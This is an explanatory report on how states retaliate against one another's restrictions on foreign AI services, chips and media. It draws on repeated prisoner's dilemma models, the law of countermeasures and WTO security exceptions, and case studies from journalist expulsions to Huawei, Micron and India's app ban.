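# Reciprocal retaliation in national restrictions on foreign AI services

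## What reciprocity means and how states restrict foreign AI

In international relations, reciprocity means that a state returns good treatment for good and bad for bad, and retaliation is the hostile form of it. Governments that distrust foreign artificial intelligence can keep it out, and the governments whose companies lose customers can respond with restrictions of their own. For example, one state may block a chatbot made in another, and some months later the second state may block the first one's chatbots. Both bans may stay in place, the restrictions may spread to chips and minerals, or the governments may strike a deal and lift both bans. The outcome depends partly on what each government wanted and partly on whether the second ban was a response to the first.

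Reciprocity matters between states because no court or police force has authority over them. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, starts from the fact that states "cannot guarantee that they will adhere to their promises". Keohane (1986) argues in *Reciprocity in international relations* that anything that produces cooperation among states must therefore work through self-help. Threatening to treat the other side as it treats you is the most obvious form of self-help and takes the fewest resources.

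### Four kinds of restriction

A market ban stops a company from offering its product to the public, either by making the offer unlawful or by blocking the website and app. Italy's data-protection authority did this to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. A procurement ban is narrower because it stops only public bodies from buying or using a product and leaves private use legal. Australia did this the following month when it banned DeepSeek from federal government devices.

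Licensing and registration rules allow a service to operate only if it meets certain conditions. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. On paper, such rules also apply to domestic companies, but they restrict foreign AI when the regulator approves only domestic products or when foreign companies cannot accept the terms. This type of restriction is the hardest of the four for outsiders to interpret, because there may be no date on which anyone decided to exclude foreign services.

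Export controls restrict what leaves a country rather than what enters it. The government requires a licence before the country's goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. The best-known case is the US limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China, imposed in October 2022. Governments can also apply export controls to the models themselves. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have covered the trained parameters of the strongest models, but the government dropped it before companies had to comply. Remote access is harder to control because traditional export laws are designed for goods that cross a border, and a company can rent the computing power of chips that stay in another country.

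The form of a reply in kind depends on whether the original measure restricts imports or exports. If one state bans another's chatbot from its market, the second can ban the first one's chatbots, provided that they are on sale there. A state that has long kept them out cannot retaliate this way. Similarly, a state can answer a chip export control in kind only if it makes chips that the other side needs. Where the matching penalty is unavailable or would hurt nobody, a government that wants to retaliate has to pick another sector. This is cross-sector retaliation, and it raises the difficult question of how to compare restrictions in different sectors.

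### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

Keohane's 1986 article in *International Organization* is the usual starting point for defining reciprocity. Its abstract defines specific reciprocity as the exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners, such as one tariff cut for another or one broadcaster ban for another. In diffuse reciprocity, the parties define equivalence less strictly, and a state may regard its partners as a group. It keeps the rules because others generally do, without checking that each state it favours returns the favour. Keohane took the idea from the sociologist Peter Blau, who distinguished economic exchange, where the parties fix the benefits precisely and need no trust, from social exchange, where the return is indefinite and rests on a sense of obligation.

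Trade policy illustrates both kinds of reciprocity. Until 1923, when the United States cut a tariff for one country, it gave other trading partners the same cut only if they made concessions in return. Under the unconditional most-favoured-nation clause, which later became the general rule of world trade, negotiators still bargained item by item, but a cut for one member went to all members at once. Keohane saw such arrangements as ways to gain some of the benefits of both kinds of reciprocity while guarding against the drawbacks of each.

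Specific reciprocity protects a state from exploitation, but it needs an agreed measure of value, and each side tends to rate its own losses higher than the other's. A government that loses chip sales and one that loses chatbot sales will not easily agree that they are even, and their dispute can lead to more penalties. Diffuse reciprocity doesn't require such a measure, but it lets some members take the benefits and give little back. A later article, *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002), treats this two-way division as too coarse and distinguishes four patterns, which it applies to Russian-American relations from 1947 to 1997. It also usefully separates how much a state expects in return from when it expects it, since a response can be equal in value but come years later.

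Keohane also saw a limit unrelated to value. When adversaries hold themselves to very different ethical standards, one may refuse to behave as the other does, which makes reciprocity impossible. His example was hostage-taking. AI restrictions raise a milder version of this problem. A government that objects to censorship cannot comfortably respond to the blocking of its country's chatbots with a censorship rule of its own, so it will look for another ground, such as data protection or national security, and its response may not look like retaliation.

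### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

*The Evolution of Cooperation*, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), gives the standard account of how threats can keep two rivals cooperating. One of its first examples, which is close to the subject of this report, is of two industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if both removed their barriers, but each does better by keeping its own whatever the other does, so the barriers stay.

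This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axelrod put numbers on it. In terms of AI services, each government either leaves its market open to the other's products or restricts them. If both stay open, each gets 3 points. If one restricts while the other stays open, the restricting government gets 5, because its companies sell in both markets and face no foreign rival at home, and the open one gets 0. If both restrict, each gets 1. Against an open partner, then, restricting pays 5 instead of 3. Against a restricting partner it pays 1 instead of 0. Two governments that reason this way once will end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. (The definition also requires that 3 exceed the average of 5 and 0. Otherwise the two could do as well by taking turns at exploiting each other.)

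The result changes if the two sides expect to meet again and neither knows which meeting will be the last. Axelrod wrote *w* for the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It falls when a player cares less about the future or when the relationship is more likely to end. Suppose one government plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. A partner that always stays open earns 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − *w*).

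The partner has two ways of cheating worth considering. It can restrict for good. That earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), and this beats staying open only when *w* is below one half. Or it can restrict, reopen and take the punishment, then restrict again. That earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a total of 5/(1 − *w*²). Staying open is at least as good when

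3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5/(1 − *w*²), which simplifies to 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5, or *w* ≥ 2/3.

Axelrod showed that, because tit for tat remembers only one move, no plan does better against it than steady openness if neither permanent restriction nor alternating between restriction and openness does. With these payoffs, tit for tat therefore sustains cooperation when *w*, the weight each side gives the next round relative to the present one, is at least two-thirds. At *w* = 0.9, steady openness yields 30 points, alternation about 26 and permanent restriction 14. At *w* = 0.6, alternation does better than openness, with about 7.8 points against 7.5.

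Slow retaliation makes it harder for states to reach the two-thirds threshold, because a round in this model is the time it takes one side to answer the other. If a government discounts the future by a tenth each year, *w* is 0.9 when replies take a year. When they take four years, *w* is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. That is just under the threshold, so the threat of retaliation no longer works, even if retaliation is certain. States expect to deal with each other for generations, and Axelrod thought the durability of relations between major powers a good reason for hope. But he warned against trying to drive a rival power into bankruptcy, since a state that sees no future in the relationship has no reason to protect it. His example was Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor after American sanctions. A government that believed a lead in AI would settle its rivalry within a few years would have a low *w*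 for the same reason.

In addition to the algebra, Axelrod ran a computer tournament of the repeated game. He invited game theorists to submit programs, and tit for tat, the simplest of the fourteen entries, won. After he published the results, tit for tat also won a second tournament with sixty-two entries. He attributed its success to four traits: it is never the first to defect, it punishes defection at once, it forgives as soon as the other side cooperates again, and it is easy to recognise.

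The weak point is error. Take two governments that both play tit for tat and have been open to each other. In one round state B wrongly concludes that state A has restricted its AI. Perhaps a company from A withdrew a service for commercial reasons and B took this for a government order. From then on each side faithfully copies the other:

| Round | State A | State B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
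| 1 | open | open, but misreads A's move | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | open | restricts | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | restricts | open | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | open | restricts | 0 | 5 |

The penalties alternate indefinitely, even though each side is only reciprocating, and each side's average payoff drops from 3 to 2.5 points a round. A second mistake can end the cycle if A misses one of B's restrictions and stays open. But if B misreads A again, both sides restrict and keep copying each other, and each gets only 1 point a round.

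When Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a player would misread any given move, players defected a good deal more, but tit for tat still came first. He nevertheless advised players to answer a provocation with slightly less than they received, so that each round of retaliation is milder than the last. Wu and Axelrod (1995) later compared remedies for random errors in carrying out a choice. A generous tit for tat, which occasionally lets an offence pass, did very well against players that had not adapted to error. Against players that had, they favoured a contrite version, which accepts punishment for its own mistakes without retaliating. Contrition requires the party at fault to know that it is at fault. In the example above, state B believes that it was wronged, so contrition cannot help and one side has to be generous.

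Returning to openness is also easier in the game than it is for governments. Players choose again in every round, so they can reopen simply by deciding to. A ban written into law continues until someone repeals it, and by then officials, domestic competitors and voters may have grown attached to it. Two governments that act on a single misreading are therefore more likely to end up with both bans in force, at 1 point each, than to take turns imposing them.

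Mutual restriction is stable once it exists, because a single state that opens up among states that always restrict is exploited and gains nothing. Axelrod found that a small group of cooperators can succeed where a single one would fail. With *w* at 0.9, a cooperator does better than the restricting majority even if only 5 per cent of its dealings are with other cooperators. For AI services, this would mean a group of states that keep their markets open to one another and closed to the rest, which would restore some openness but deepen the division between blocs.

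### Deadlock

The analysis so far assumes that both governments prefer two open markets to two closed ones. If they prefer two closed markets, the game is what political scientists call deadlock. The earlier payoffs for these two outcomes are swapped, so mutual restriction is worth 3 and mutual openness is worth 1. Each government still most wants to restrict while the other stays open, and least wants to stay open while the other restricts. But if one government threatens "if you ban our models, we will ban yours", the other can ban them and get its second-best result instead of its third-best. No value of *w* makes such a threat work. Oye sensibly advised asking whether two states in conflict had a common interest before asking why they failed to realise it.

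Deadlock, in which a government prefers mutual restriction to mutual openness, is plausible for AI. A government may see foreign chatbots as a channel for propaganda or espionage, or may want to shelter its own developers until they can compete. Either motive can make closing its market attractive even if it loses access to the other side's. If only one side has this preference, the other can retaliate as promptly and proportionately as theory recommends and still win no concessions. A government may also prefer mutual restriction for AI on its ministries' computers but open trade in consumer apps.

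These preferences come largely from inside the state, and Axelrod's model takes them as given. Joanne Gowa objected to this in her review of his book, which appeared in the same issue of *International Organization* as Keohane's article. She argued that the model understates the influence of domestic factors on conflict and so exaggerates the value of its advice for states. Her objection doesn't affect the mathematics, but it means that nobody can tell from the sequence of moves alone whether two closed markets are a failed prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock that suits both governments, because both can produce the same series of bans.

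### Retorsion, countermeasures and trade law

International law classifies hostile responses by whether they would be lawful on their own. Retorsion is unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation. The commentary in a United Nations document on the subject gives embargoes, limits on diplomatic contact and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. A state may use retorsion at any time and needs no justification. Most restrictions on foreign AI are probably retorsion, because few treaties oblige a state to admit a foreign chatbot or to sell its chips.

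In international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes in response to another state's breach of an obligation owed to it. Under the International Law Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, the injured state must call on the other to comply and offer to negotiate. It may use the measure only to bring the other state back into compliance, not to punish it, so the measure should be reversible as far as possible and must end when the breach does. The measure must also be "commensurate with the injury suffered" (United Nations, *Article 51. Proportionality*), but it need not be the same kind of act as the breach. The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001 and commended them to governments (Tams 2002), and courts have since relied on them heavily. Officials use "countermeasure"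 far more loosely, for almost any trade response, so a government that announces one is not necessarily alleging a breach of law.

The treaty that an AI ban is most likely to breach is the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s General Agreement on Trade in Services. It obliges members to open only the service sectors they have listed, and most of the lists predate commercial chatbots. But its most-favoured-nation duty applies more widely and generally bars a member from treating one member's services worse than another's. A ban that singles out one country's AI therefore needs an exception, and Article XIV *bis* provides one for security. It allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in a short list of circumstances that includes war or another "emergency in international relations".

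WTO members disagree about who decides whether the security exception applies. The United States has long maintained that each state judges for itself. In 2019 a WTO panel read the almost identical clause of the goods agreement differently, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit. It held that a panel may check whether an emergency exists and that ordinary political or economic differences do not amount to one, but it left states wide latitude over what their security requires. The ruling has had limited practical effect. Since December 2019 the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases, so a government that loses can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing. WTO rules do provide for authorised retaliation, which must equal the harm done and should fall first in the same sector. Governments bypass this supervised form of specific reciprocity when both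 sides of a dispute claim the security exception.

### When a matching restriction is not retaliation

When two states ban each other's AI within a year, the later ban may be retaliation, but there are at least four other possible explanations. The second government may have copied the first because the first had shown that such a ban was feasible, or had published reasons that applied equally well elsewhere. Such imitation often spreads among allies, who have no quarrel with each other. The ban may be industrial policy that the government would have adopted anyway to give its own developers a protected market. It may come from a security review that was already under way. Or the government may have created the restriction to have something to give up in a coming negotiation.

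Governments also have mixed motives and reasons to misstate them. A government that wants to avoid escalation, or to stay within the security exception, may present retaliation as a routine safety decision. It may also present a ban meant to help its own industry as a forced response, because that sounds better. Four facts about each pair of measures still narrow the possible explanations.

The plainest test for reciprocity is whether the government named a trigger. An official statement that ties a ban to a particular foreign act is good evidence that the two are connected, though not that the act was the real cause. A government's silence is weaker evidence that there was no connection.

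Whether a state responds with the same kind of restriction helps identify retaliation mostly when combined with other evidence. A broadcaster ban that answers another state's broadcaster ban suggests deliberate matching, but a chatbot ban that follows another state's chatbot ban could also be imitation. Retaliation in a different sector is easier to identify, since a government that limits mineral exports in response to another's chip rules is not copying them.

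Administrations need months to write regulations, so a reply within days shows that officials had prepared it in advance or used powers already in place. A reply that comes several years later could have many other causes, and in a repeated game it is also a poor deterrent.

The most useful evidence of whether a restriction is retaliatory is whether the government lifted it when the other side withdrew the measure that triggered it. Under both tit for tat and the law of countermeasures, a penalty for an act should end when the act does. If the restriction outlasts its trigger, the government evidently wanted it for its own sake. If both end together, retaliation is the likely explanation, though a restriction imposed as a bargaining chip would also end then, usually as part of a larger deal. This test can be applied only when the side that moved first backs down.

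## Expelled journalists and banned broadcasters, 2020 to 2024

Governments expelled each other's reporters and banned each other's broadcasters before any of them banned a foreign chatbot. In four exchanges between 2020 and 2024, the targeted government retaliated in kind within six weeks.

| First measure | Reply | Delay | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US caps the staff of Chinese state media, 2 March 2020 | China expels at least 13 American reporters, 18 March | About two weeks | Both sides eased visa rules from November 2021 |
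| Britain revokes the licence of China's CGTN, 4 February 2021 | China bans BBC World News, 12 February | About a week | None, though CGTN regained access through France |
| German regulators prohibit RT's German channel, 2 February 2022 | Russia closes Deutsche Welle's Moscow bureau, 3 February | One day | None; both sides added bans a month later |
| EU bans four outlets, 17 May 2024 | Russia blocks 81 European outlets, 25 June | 39 days | None by the end of 2025 |

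### The United States and China, 2020

On 18 February 2020 the US State Department classed five Chinese media organisations as foreign missions, saying that the Chinese state controls them. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *U.S. reclassifies 5 Chinese state media organizations as 'foreign missions'* (2020), they included the Xinhua news agency and China Global Television Network (CGTN). The next day China expelled three *Wall Street Journal* reporters. The timing suggests retaliation, but China blamed an opinion piece the newspaper had published two weeks earlier, which criticised China's handling of the coronavirus.

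China's response to the second American step was clearer. On 2 March the State Department capped the number of Chinese citizens that the designated outlets could employ in the United States. The outlets employed about 160, and the cap allowed 100: 59 at Xinhua, 30 at CGTN, nine at China Daily's distributor and two at China Radio International, according to Ednews' *State Department to cap number of Chinese citizens employed by state media*. In its announcement, reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, the department accused China of years of surveillance and harassment of foreign journalists.

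Two weeks later, China gave American reporters at *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* ten days to hand in any press credentials due to expire in 2020. The order expelled at least 13 journalists, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *China expels at least 13 US journalists in retaliatory move* (2020). It also barred them from reporting in Hong Kong, according to WNYC's *China Pulls Credentials From Journalists At 3 Major U.S. Publications* (2020). The foreign ministry said it was responding to the staff cap and called the expulsions "legitimate and justified self-defense", according to DW's *China expels 13 US journalists* (2020).

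The same Chinese order required the three newspapers, *Time* and Voice of America to report their staff, finances and property in China, matching the five Chinese outlets that had a similar reporting duty. In June the State Department designated four more Chinese outlets as foreign missions, which also had to disclose their staff and property "as if they were foreign embassies" (Axios, *U.S. designates 4 more Chinese media outlets as "foreign missions"*, 2020). Nine days later China demanded the same from four American organisations, including the Associated Press and National Public Radio. Washington added six Chinese outlets in October, and five days later China named six more American ones, making the exchange an unusually exact case of specific reciprocity.

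It is harder to judge whether the expulsions were proportionate. The cap eliminated about 60 jobs at Chinese state media, and China expelled fewer journalists than that. In a May 2020 rule on journalists' visas, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Period of Admission and Extensions of Stay* (2020), the US Department of Homeland Security rejected China's description of its measures as reciprocal and called them an escalation against a free press. Each government was right by its own measure, since China was comparing jobs and the United States was comparing losses of independent reporting.

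The May rule responded to China's treatment of foreign journalists. Since 1985 foreign journalists had been able to stay in the United States for as long as their assignment lasted. The rule limited holders of mainland Chinese passports to 90 days, with extensions of up to 90 days each. Its legal basis was the 1952 statute that created the journalist visa, which makes the visa available only "upon a basis of reciprocity". But most foreign reporters in China could still stay longer before needing an extension than the new American limit allowed. Chinese press credentials typically lasted a year, although a quarter of the correspondents whom the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China surveyed had received visas for less than that. Axelrod's advice to respond with slightly less than one has received would have supported a milder rule.

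### The visa understanding of November 2021

By May 2021, American reporters in China were in a worse position than other foreign reporters. That month, China let foreign correspondents leave and return on their existing visas, but not US reporters working for US outlets.

The two governments reached an agreement on journalist visas shortly before a video meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2021, and it became public on 16 November, after the meeting. The Chinese foreign ministry set out three points, according to Inquirer's *China, US to issue one-year multiple entry visas to journalists*. Journalists already posted in either country could leave and return. Each side would issue one-year, multiple-entry visas to the other's journalists. The United States would immediately begin changing its rules on how long Chinese journalists could stay, after which China would treat American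 journalists equally.

A visa's validity is the period in which its holder may travel to the border, while the period of stay is how long the holder may remain after entering. The State Department could extend a visa's validity quickly, but Homeland Security had to amend a federal regulation to change the 90-day stay.

The United States was supposed to go first. Global Times' *US pledges to issue 1-year, multiple-entry visas for Chinese journalists* (2021), from a Chinese state newspaper, stressed that China would follow once the American promise was in place. But China did much of its part while the 90-day limit still applied. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Period of Admission and Extensions of Stay* (2022), China issued visas to all the reporters for whom the State Department had requested them in November 2021, enough to raise the number of American journalists in the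 country by 30 per cent, and sped up re-entry visas for those already there. The 2022 rule raised the limit for Chinese journalists to one year and took effect on 13 October, eleven months after the announcement.

Homeland Security also changed the rule so that the Secretary can set the limit at any length up to a year by publishing a notice, after considering how long American journalists may stay in China and how China treats them. The department gave the example of a cut from one year to six months. This comes close to writing tit for tat into regulation, because the Secretary can tighten the limit when China does and relax it just as fast.

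Each government gave up its visa restrictions when the other did, so by the test of withdrawal the restrictions were at least partly retaliation or bargaining chips. Both sides evidently preferred mutual access to mutual restriction, which rules out deadlock on visas. The three points did not cover the staff caps, the foreign-mission designations or the reporting duties on American outlets, and Homeland Security still described working conditions for US reporters in China as "far from fully satisfactory".

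The American half of the understanding nearly collapsed in 2026. The Department of Homeland Security proposed ending open-ended stays for foreign journalists of every nationality in August 2025 and published the final rule in July 2026. Most journalists would get 240 days, and mainland Chinese citizens would get 90. The department said fixed periods would help it vet visa holders. *China warns of reciprocal countermeasures after US shortens foreign journalist visas* (Tang, 2026) reported that China called the shorter limit discriminatory and reserved the right to respond in kind.

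A court intervened before either happened. Dennis Saylor, a federal judge in Boston, postponed the rule in September and struck it down on 16 November as "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", according to AFP's *US judge tosses new visa rules for foreign students, journalists* (2026). The one-year limit of 2022 therefore still stands. Universities and unions brought the lawsuit, and Saylor's reasoning was mostly about foreign students, whom the same rule covered, and had little to do with China. The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026) recorded on 18 November that the government had not yet said whether it would appeal against the final judgment. The 2021 bargain therefore survives on the American side, for now, because of a domestic lawsuit rather than the threat of Chinese retaliation.

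### CGTN and the BBC, 2021

The British regulator, Ofcom, said it revoked CGTN's licence because the company holding it only distributed the channel, while British law requires a licence holder to control the channel's programmes. CGTN proposed transferring the licence to another company, but Ofcom refused because the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled that company, and British law bars political bodies from holding licences. Ofcom's stated reasons did not concern China's treatment of the BBC.

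China's broadcasting regulator did not mention Ofcom either. It accused BBC World News of breaking Chinese rules that news must be true and fair and must not harm national interests, and it refused to renew the channel's permission for another year. The evidence linking this decision to CGTN is its timing and the foreign ministry's earlier statement, which condemned Ofcom's decision and reserved the right to respond. Another possible trigger was the BBC's broadcast, early that month, of allegations of systematic rape in the Xinjiang detention camps. Chinese officials were also already attacking the BBC's coverage of the pandemic. Retaliation is still the most likely explanation for the date, but China had other reasons to want the channel off air.

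In March 2021 the French regulator concluded that CGTN fell under French jurisdiction because of its satellite link. A European treaty on cross-border television then allowed the channel back into Britain. CGTN's return was not enough to get BBC World News readmitted to China. This is an imperfect test of China's motive, because Britain had never withdrawn its decision against CGTN.

### RT and Deutsche Welle, 2022

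RT, the Russian state broadcaster, launched a German-language television channel in December 2021 without a German licence. It relied on a Serbian licence and the European Convention on Transfrontier Television. The German media regulators held that the channel needed a German licence because a company in Berlin was producing it. German law does not grant licences to broadcasters under state control, and the regulators prohibited the channel on 2 February 2022.

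Russia's foreign ministry retaliated the next day, citing Germany's action against RT's channel. It closed the Moscow bureau of Deutsche Welle, Germany's publicly funded international broadcaster, cancelled its staff's accreditation and ended its broadcasts in Russia. German officials objected that the cases were different because Deutsche Welle had permission to work in Moscow, while RT's channel had no permission to broadcast in Germany. Russia must have prepared the measures in advance to respond so quickly, and the ministry described them as only a first stage.

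Russia invaded Ukraine three weeks later, so nobody can say whether the two sides would have settled. In early March the EU suspended RT's channels across the bloc, and Russia blocked Deutsche Welle's website within days. Russia had improvised its earlier replies, but that summer it passed a law that lets its prosecutor general close foreign news bureaus in response to restrictions on Russian media abroad.

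### The EU ban and Russia's list of 81, 2024

In May 2024 the EU banned the distribution of the news agency RIA Novosti, the newspapers *Izvestia* and *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, and the Prague-based website Voice of Europe, accusing all four of spreading propaganda for the war in Ukraine. The ban took effect on 25 June, 39 days after the EU adopted it. That same day, Russia blocked 81 outlets from 25 EU countries, including Agence France-Presse, *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde*.

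In June 2024, Russia blocked 81 European media outlets in response to the EU's ban on four Russian ones. Russia's ban was far larger by number of outlets, but each Russian outlet had lost access to 27 national markets, while each European outlet lost access to one. There is no neutral way to choose between counting outlets and counting markets.

Russia offered to reconsider if the EU lifted its restrictions. The EU had tied its bans to the end of the war and the propaganda, so unblocking *Le Monde* would not have met its conditions. Britain and Germany had the same problem. Ofcom could not lawfully return CGTN's licence in exchange for the BBC's readmission, and the German regulators could not waive the licence requirement to get a bureau in Moscow reopened. Journalist visas were easier to trade because officials on both sides had discretion over them. A legal ground other than reciprocity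 may make the first ban more defensible, but it also rules out the obvious way to end the exchange, which is for both sides to lift their bans.

### Why news media suit retaliation in kind

A government can retaliate in kind only if it has a comparable target, and with news organisations it usually does. China could respond to restrictions on Xinhua's bureaus by restricting American ones, and Russia could respond to restrictions on RT by restricting Deutsche Welle. Neither government needed to find an equivalent penalty in minerals or tariffs. China could not retaliate in kind against many American websites and apps, because it had blocked them long before 2020.

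Such bans are also easy to impose, because governments already license broadcasters and accredit reporters, so an official can act with a single order. Few domestic businesses lose a supplier, and the penalty becomes public immediately because the outlet reports it.

Xinhua and *The New York Times* are both news organisations, but Xinhua belongs to the Chinese state, while the *Times* is a private company that often criticises the US government. Expelling *Times* reporters therefore punishes Washington only indirectly. The United States has no equivalent target, because China has no large independent newspapers that send reporters abroad.

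### Whether open societies lose more

This asymmetry supports an objection to reciprocal expulsions. A government that dislikes foreign reporting can use them to remove journalists it already wanted gone, while the open society loses reporting from the closed one. In March 2020, the Committee to Protect Journalists called China's expulsions "entirely predictable retaliation" and urged both governments to negotiate.

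The figures for China are largely consistent with this. According to the correspondents' club, China forced out nine foreign journalists between 2013 and 2019, and 18 from American outlets in 2020. Homeland Security observed that expelled reporters had tended to cover subjects such as the Xinjiang camps and corruption among senior leaders. Americans lost much of that coverage, but they lost little when Xinhua's bureau in the United States shrank.

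China later let American reporters in, in exchange for longer stays for its own journalists. It would not have made that trade if it had only wanted to be rid of them. Closed states value their outlets abroad, which gives the other side some leverage. Restraint did not protect reporters before 2020 either. In 2018, when the United States still admitted Chinese journalists for open-ended stays, China refused to renew the visa of BuzzFeed's bureau chief, who had reported on mass detention in Xinjiang.

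The objection is weaker for television channels than for reporters. Before the 2021 ban, BBC World News was available in mainland China mostly in international hotels, so the ban removed little that ordinary Chinese viewers could see. A BBC correspondent's departure from China the following month, after sustained threats, was probably a greater loss to the outside world. An open state that restricts foreign channels risks a modest loss if the other government restricts only channels in return. If that government expels reporters, as China and Russia did, the open state loses reporting that the return of a channel can't replace.

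## Huawei, TikTok and the first retaliation laws

China began blocking the largest American internet platforms eleven years before the United States tried to ban a Chinese app. It cut off YouTube in March 2009, then Facebook and Twitter that July after deadly riots in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in March 2010 and redirected users to its Hong Kong site. China blocked Instagram and most of Google's remaining services in 2014, and WhatsApp in 2017.

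The Chinese government imposed these blocks to control what its citizens could read and post, not in response to any foreign restriction, and it made Chinese platforms censor too. But the blocks also protected domestic companies from foreign competitors. David Moschella of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *The TikTok Debate Should Start With Reciprocity; Everything Else Is Secondary* (2023) that they helped Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to dominate at home and gain ground abroad. China used to say that its own companies needed time to develop, yet it kept most of the blocks after those companies could compete anywhere. Moschella concludes that the purpose is now censorship. If he is right, China prefers two closed markets to two open ones, which game theorists call deadlock, and no threat to ban Chinese apps could have persuaded it to unblock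 Facebook.

For years the United States had no matching penalty because few Americans used Chinese platforms. Trade law was little help either. Compact's *The Trade Hawk Case for Banning TikTok* describes how, in the 1990s, people widely assumed that governments could not regulate the flow of information online, and trade negotiators paid little attention to digital services. The US Trade Representative added website blocking to its annual list of foreign trade barriers in 2016 but imposed no penalty for it.

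Who retaliated against whom therefore depends on the starting date. If the count starts in 2009, the American bans of 2020 can be seen as long-delayed retaliation. Chinese officials usually start in May 2019, when the United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology.

### Huawei and an empty blacklist

Huawei is the world's largest maker of telecom equipment. On 15 May 2019 the US Commerce Department announced that it would add the company and 68 affiliates to its Entity List, the register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The department cited criminal charges that Huawei had evaded American sanctions on Iran. The licence requirement covered chips and software, and Google stopped supplying its apps for new Huawei phones.

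China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) responded in kind within about two weeks, at least on paper. On 31 May it announced its own blacklist, the Unreliable Entity List, for foreign companies that cut off Chinese ones. But MOFCOM did not issue the rules for another sixteen months (Tang, 2020, *Navigating Chinese Unreliable Entity List*), and it named no company until February 2023. It then listed Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary for selling arms to Taiwan, a reason unrelated to Huawei.

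Punishing the companies that had obeyed the Entity List risked hurting China too. Qualcomm made chips that Chinese phone makers needed, and Apple's suppliers employed huge numbers of Chinese workers. In May 2020, after Washington tightened the rules on Huawei, a Chinese state newspaper named both as candidates for punishment, but MOFCOM listed neither. China could copy the American penalty but could not do the same damage with it, because no American company depended on Chinese technology as Huawei depended on American chips.

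The Entity Listing also looked briefly like a bargaining chip. After meeting Xi Jinping in June 2019, Donald Trump said American companies could go on selling to Huawei, and the Commerce Department later granted some licences. But the listing outlasted the trade deal the two governments signed in January 2020, and the department tightened it twice that year.

### Ericsson's lost contracts

China's response to Sweden was quieter and did more damage. On 20 October 2020, on the advice of the armed forces and the security service, the Swedish telecom regulator barred equipment from Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE from new 5G networks. It gave operators until the start of 2025 to remove equipment they had installed. The Chinese foreign ministry urged Sweden to reverse the decision and warned of harm to Swedish companies in China.

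Ericsson, the Swedish maker of network equipment, was the obvious company to punish. Its chief executive, Börje Ekholm, lobbied the Swedish government against the ban and warned investors that the company might lose business in China. In July 2021 the state-owned operator China Mobile awarded Ericsson about 2 per cent of the contracts in its next large round of 5G base stations, down from 11 per cent in the previous year's round. Ericsson's sales in mainland China for the second quarter of 2021 were about 2.5 billion kronor lower than a year earlier.

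China never announced a measure against Ericsson, so the case for retaliation rests on inference. Retaliation is the best explanation for 2021, given the foreign ministry's warning and the contrast with Nokia, although Chinese operators might also have been shifting to domestic suppliers. Nokia's home country, Finland, had not barred Huawei by name, and Nokia won about 4 per cent of the same round after winning nothing the year before. Retaliation explains later years less well. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Ericsson and Nokia's combined share of Chinese mobile networks had fallen from 12 per cent in 2020 to about 4 per cent in 2024, which suggests that China was by then replacing foreign equipment whatever the supplier's government had done.

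A government can easily deny that it is punishing a company through state purchasing. But such a measure is hard to use in negotiations, since a government cannot offer to lift a measure it does not admit to. Sweden kept its ban, and its courts rejected Huawei's appeals.

### Micron and a security review

China acted openly against Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, but did not mention retaliation. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, opened a security review of Micron's products on 31 March 2023. On 21 May it announced that the products posed serious risks and told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no technical findings. The US Commerce Department said the restrictions had no basis in fact.

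By then the United States had restricted chip exports to China and put YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, on the Entity List. Congress had also passed a ban, starting in December 2027, on federal purchases of products containing chips from YMTC and two other Chinese companies. China's order was close to a reply in kind, since both measures limited purchases of memory chips. Micron was a good target because South Korean and Chinese manufacturers could supply most of what it sold, so China lost little by restricting it. China would have lost more by restricting Qualcomm.

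China restricted Micron on the same legal ground the United States had used against Huawei's network equipment, that foreign products in sensitive systems endanger national security. Outsiders can't test such a claim when the regulator publishes no findings. But China had bought Micron's chips for years without finding a problem and reviewed the company a few months after the American measures, so retaliation is by far the most likely reason. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron planned to stop selling server chips to data centres in China because the business had never recovered. By then, neither government had lifted its restriction.

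### India's ban on 59 apps

India imposed the first large ban on Chinese apps. On 15 June 2020, twenty Indian soldiers died in hand-to-hand fighting with Chinese soldiers in the Galwan Valley, on the disputed Himalayan border. Two weeks later India banned 59 Chinese apps, including WeChat and TikTok, which had about 200 million users in India. The government cited the theft of users' data, but the timing and the list, which contained only Chinese apps, point to the border clash as the reason. The ban is best read as cross-sector retaliation, an economic penalty for a military act.

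China protested, and its embassy suggested that India had broken WTO rules, but Beijing announced no ban on Indian apps. Hardly anyone in China used Indian apps, so there was little to ban. The Indian news agency ANI reported that people in China could reach Indian websites only through a virtual private network (VPN), but Beijing did not confirm any new block.

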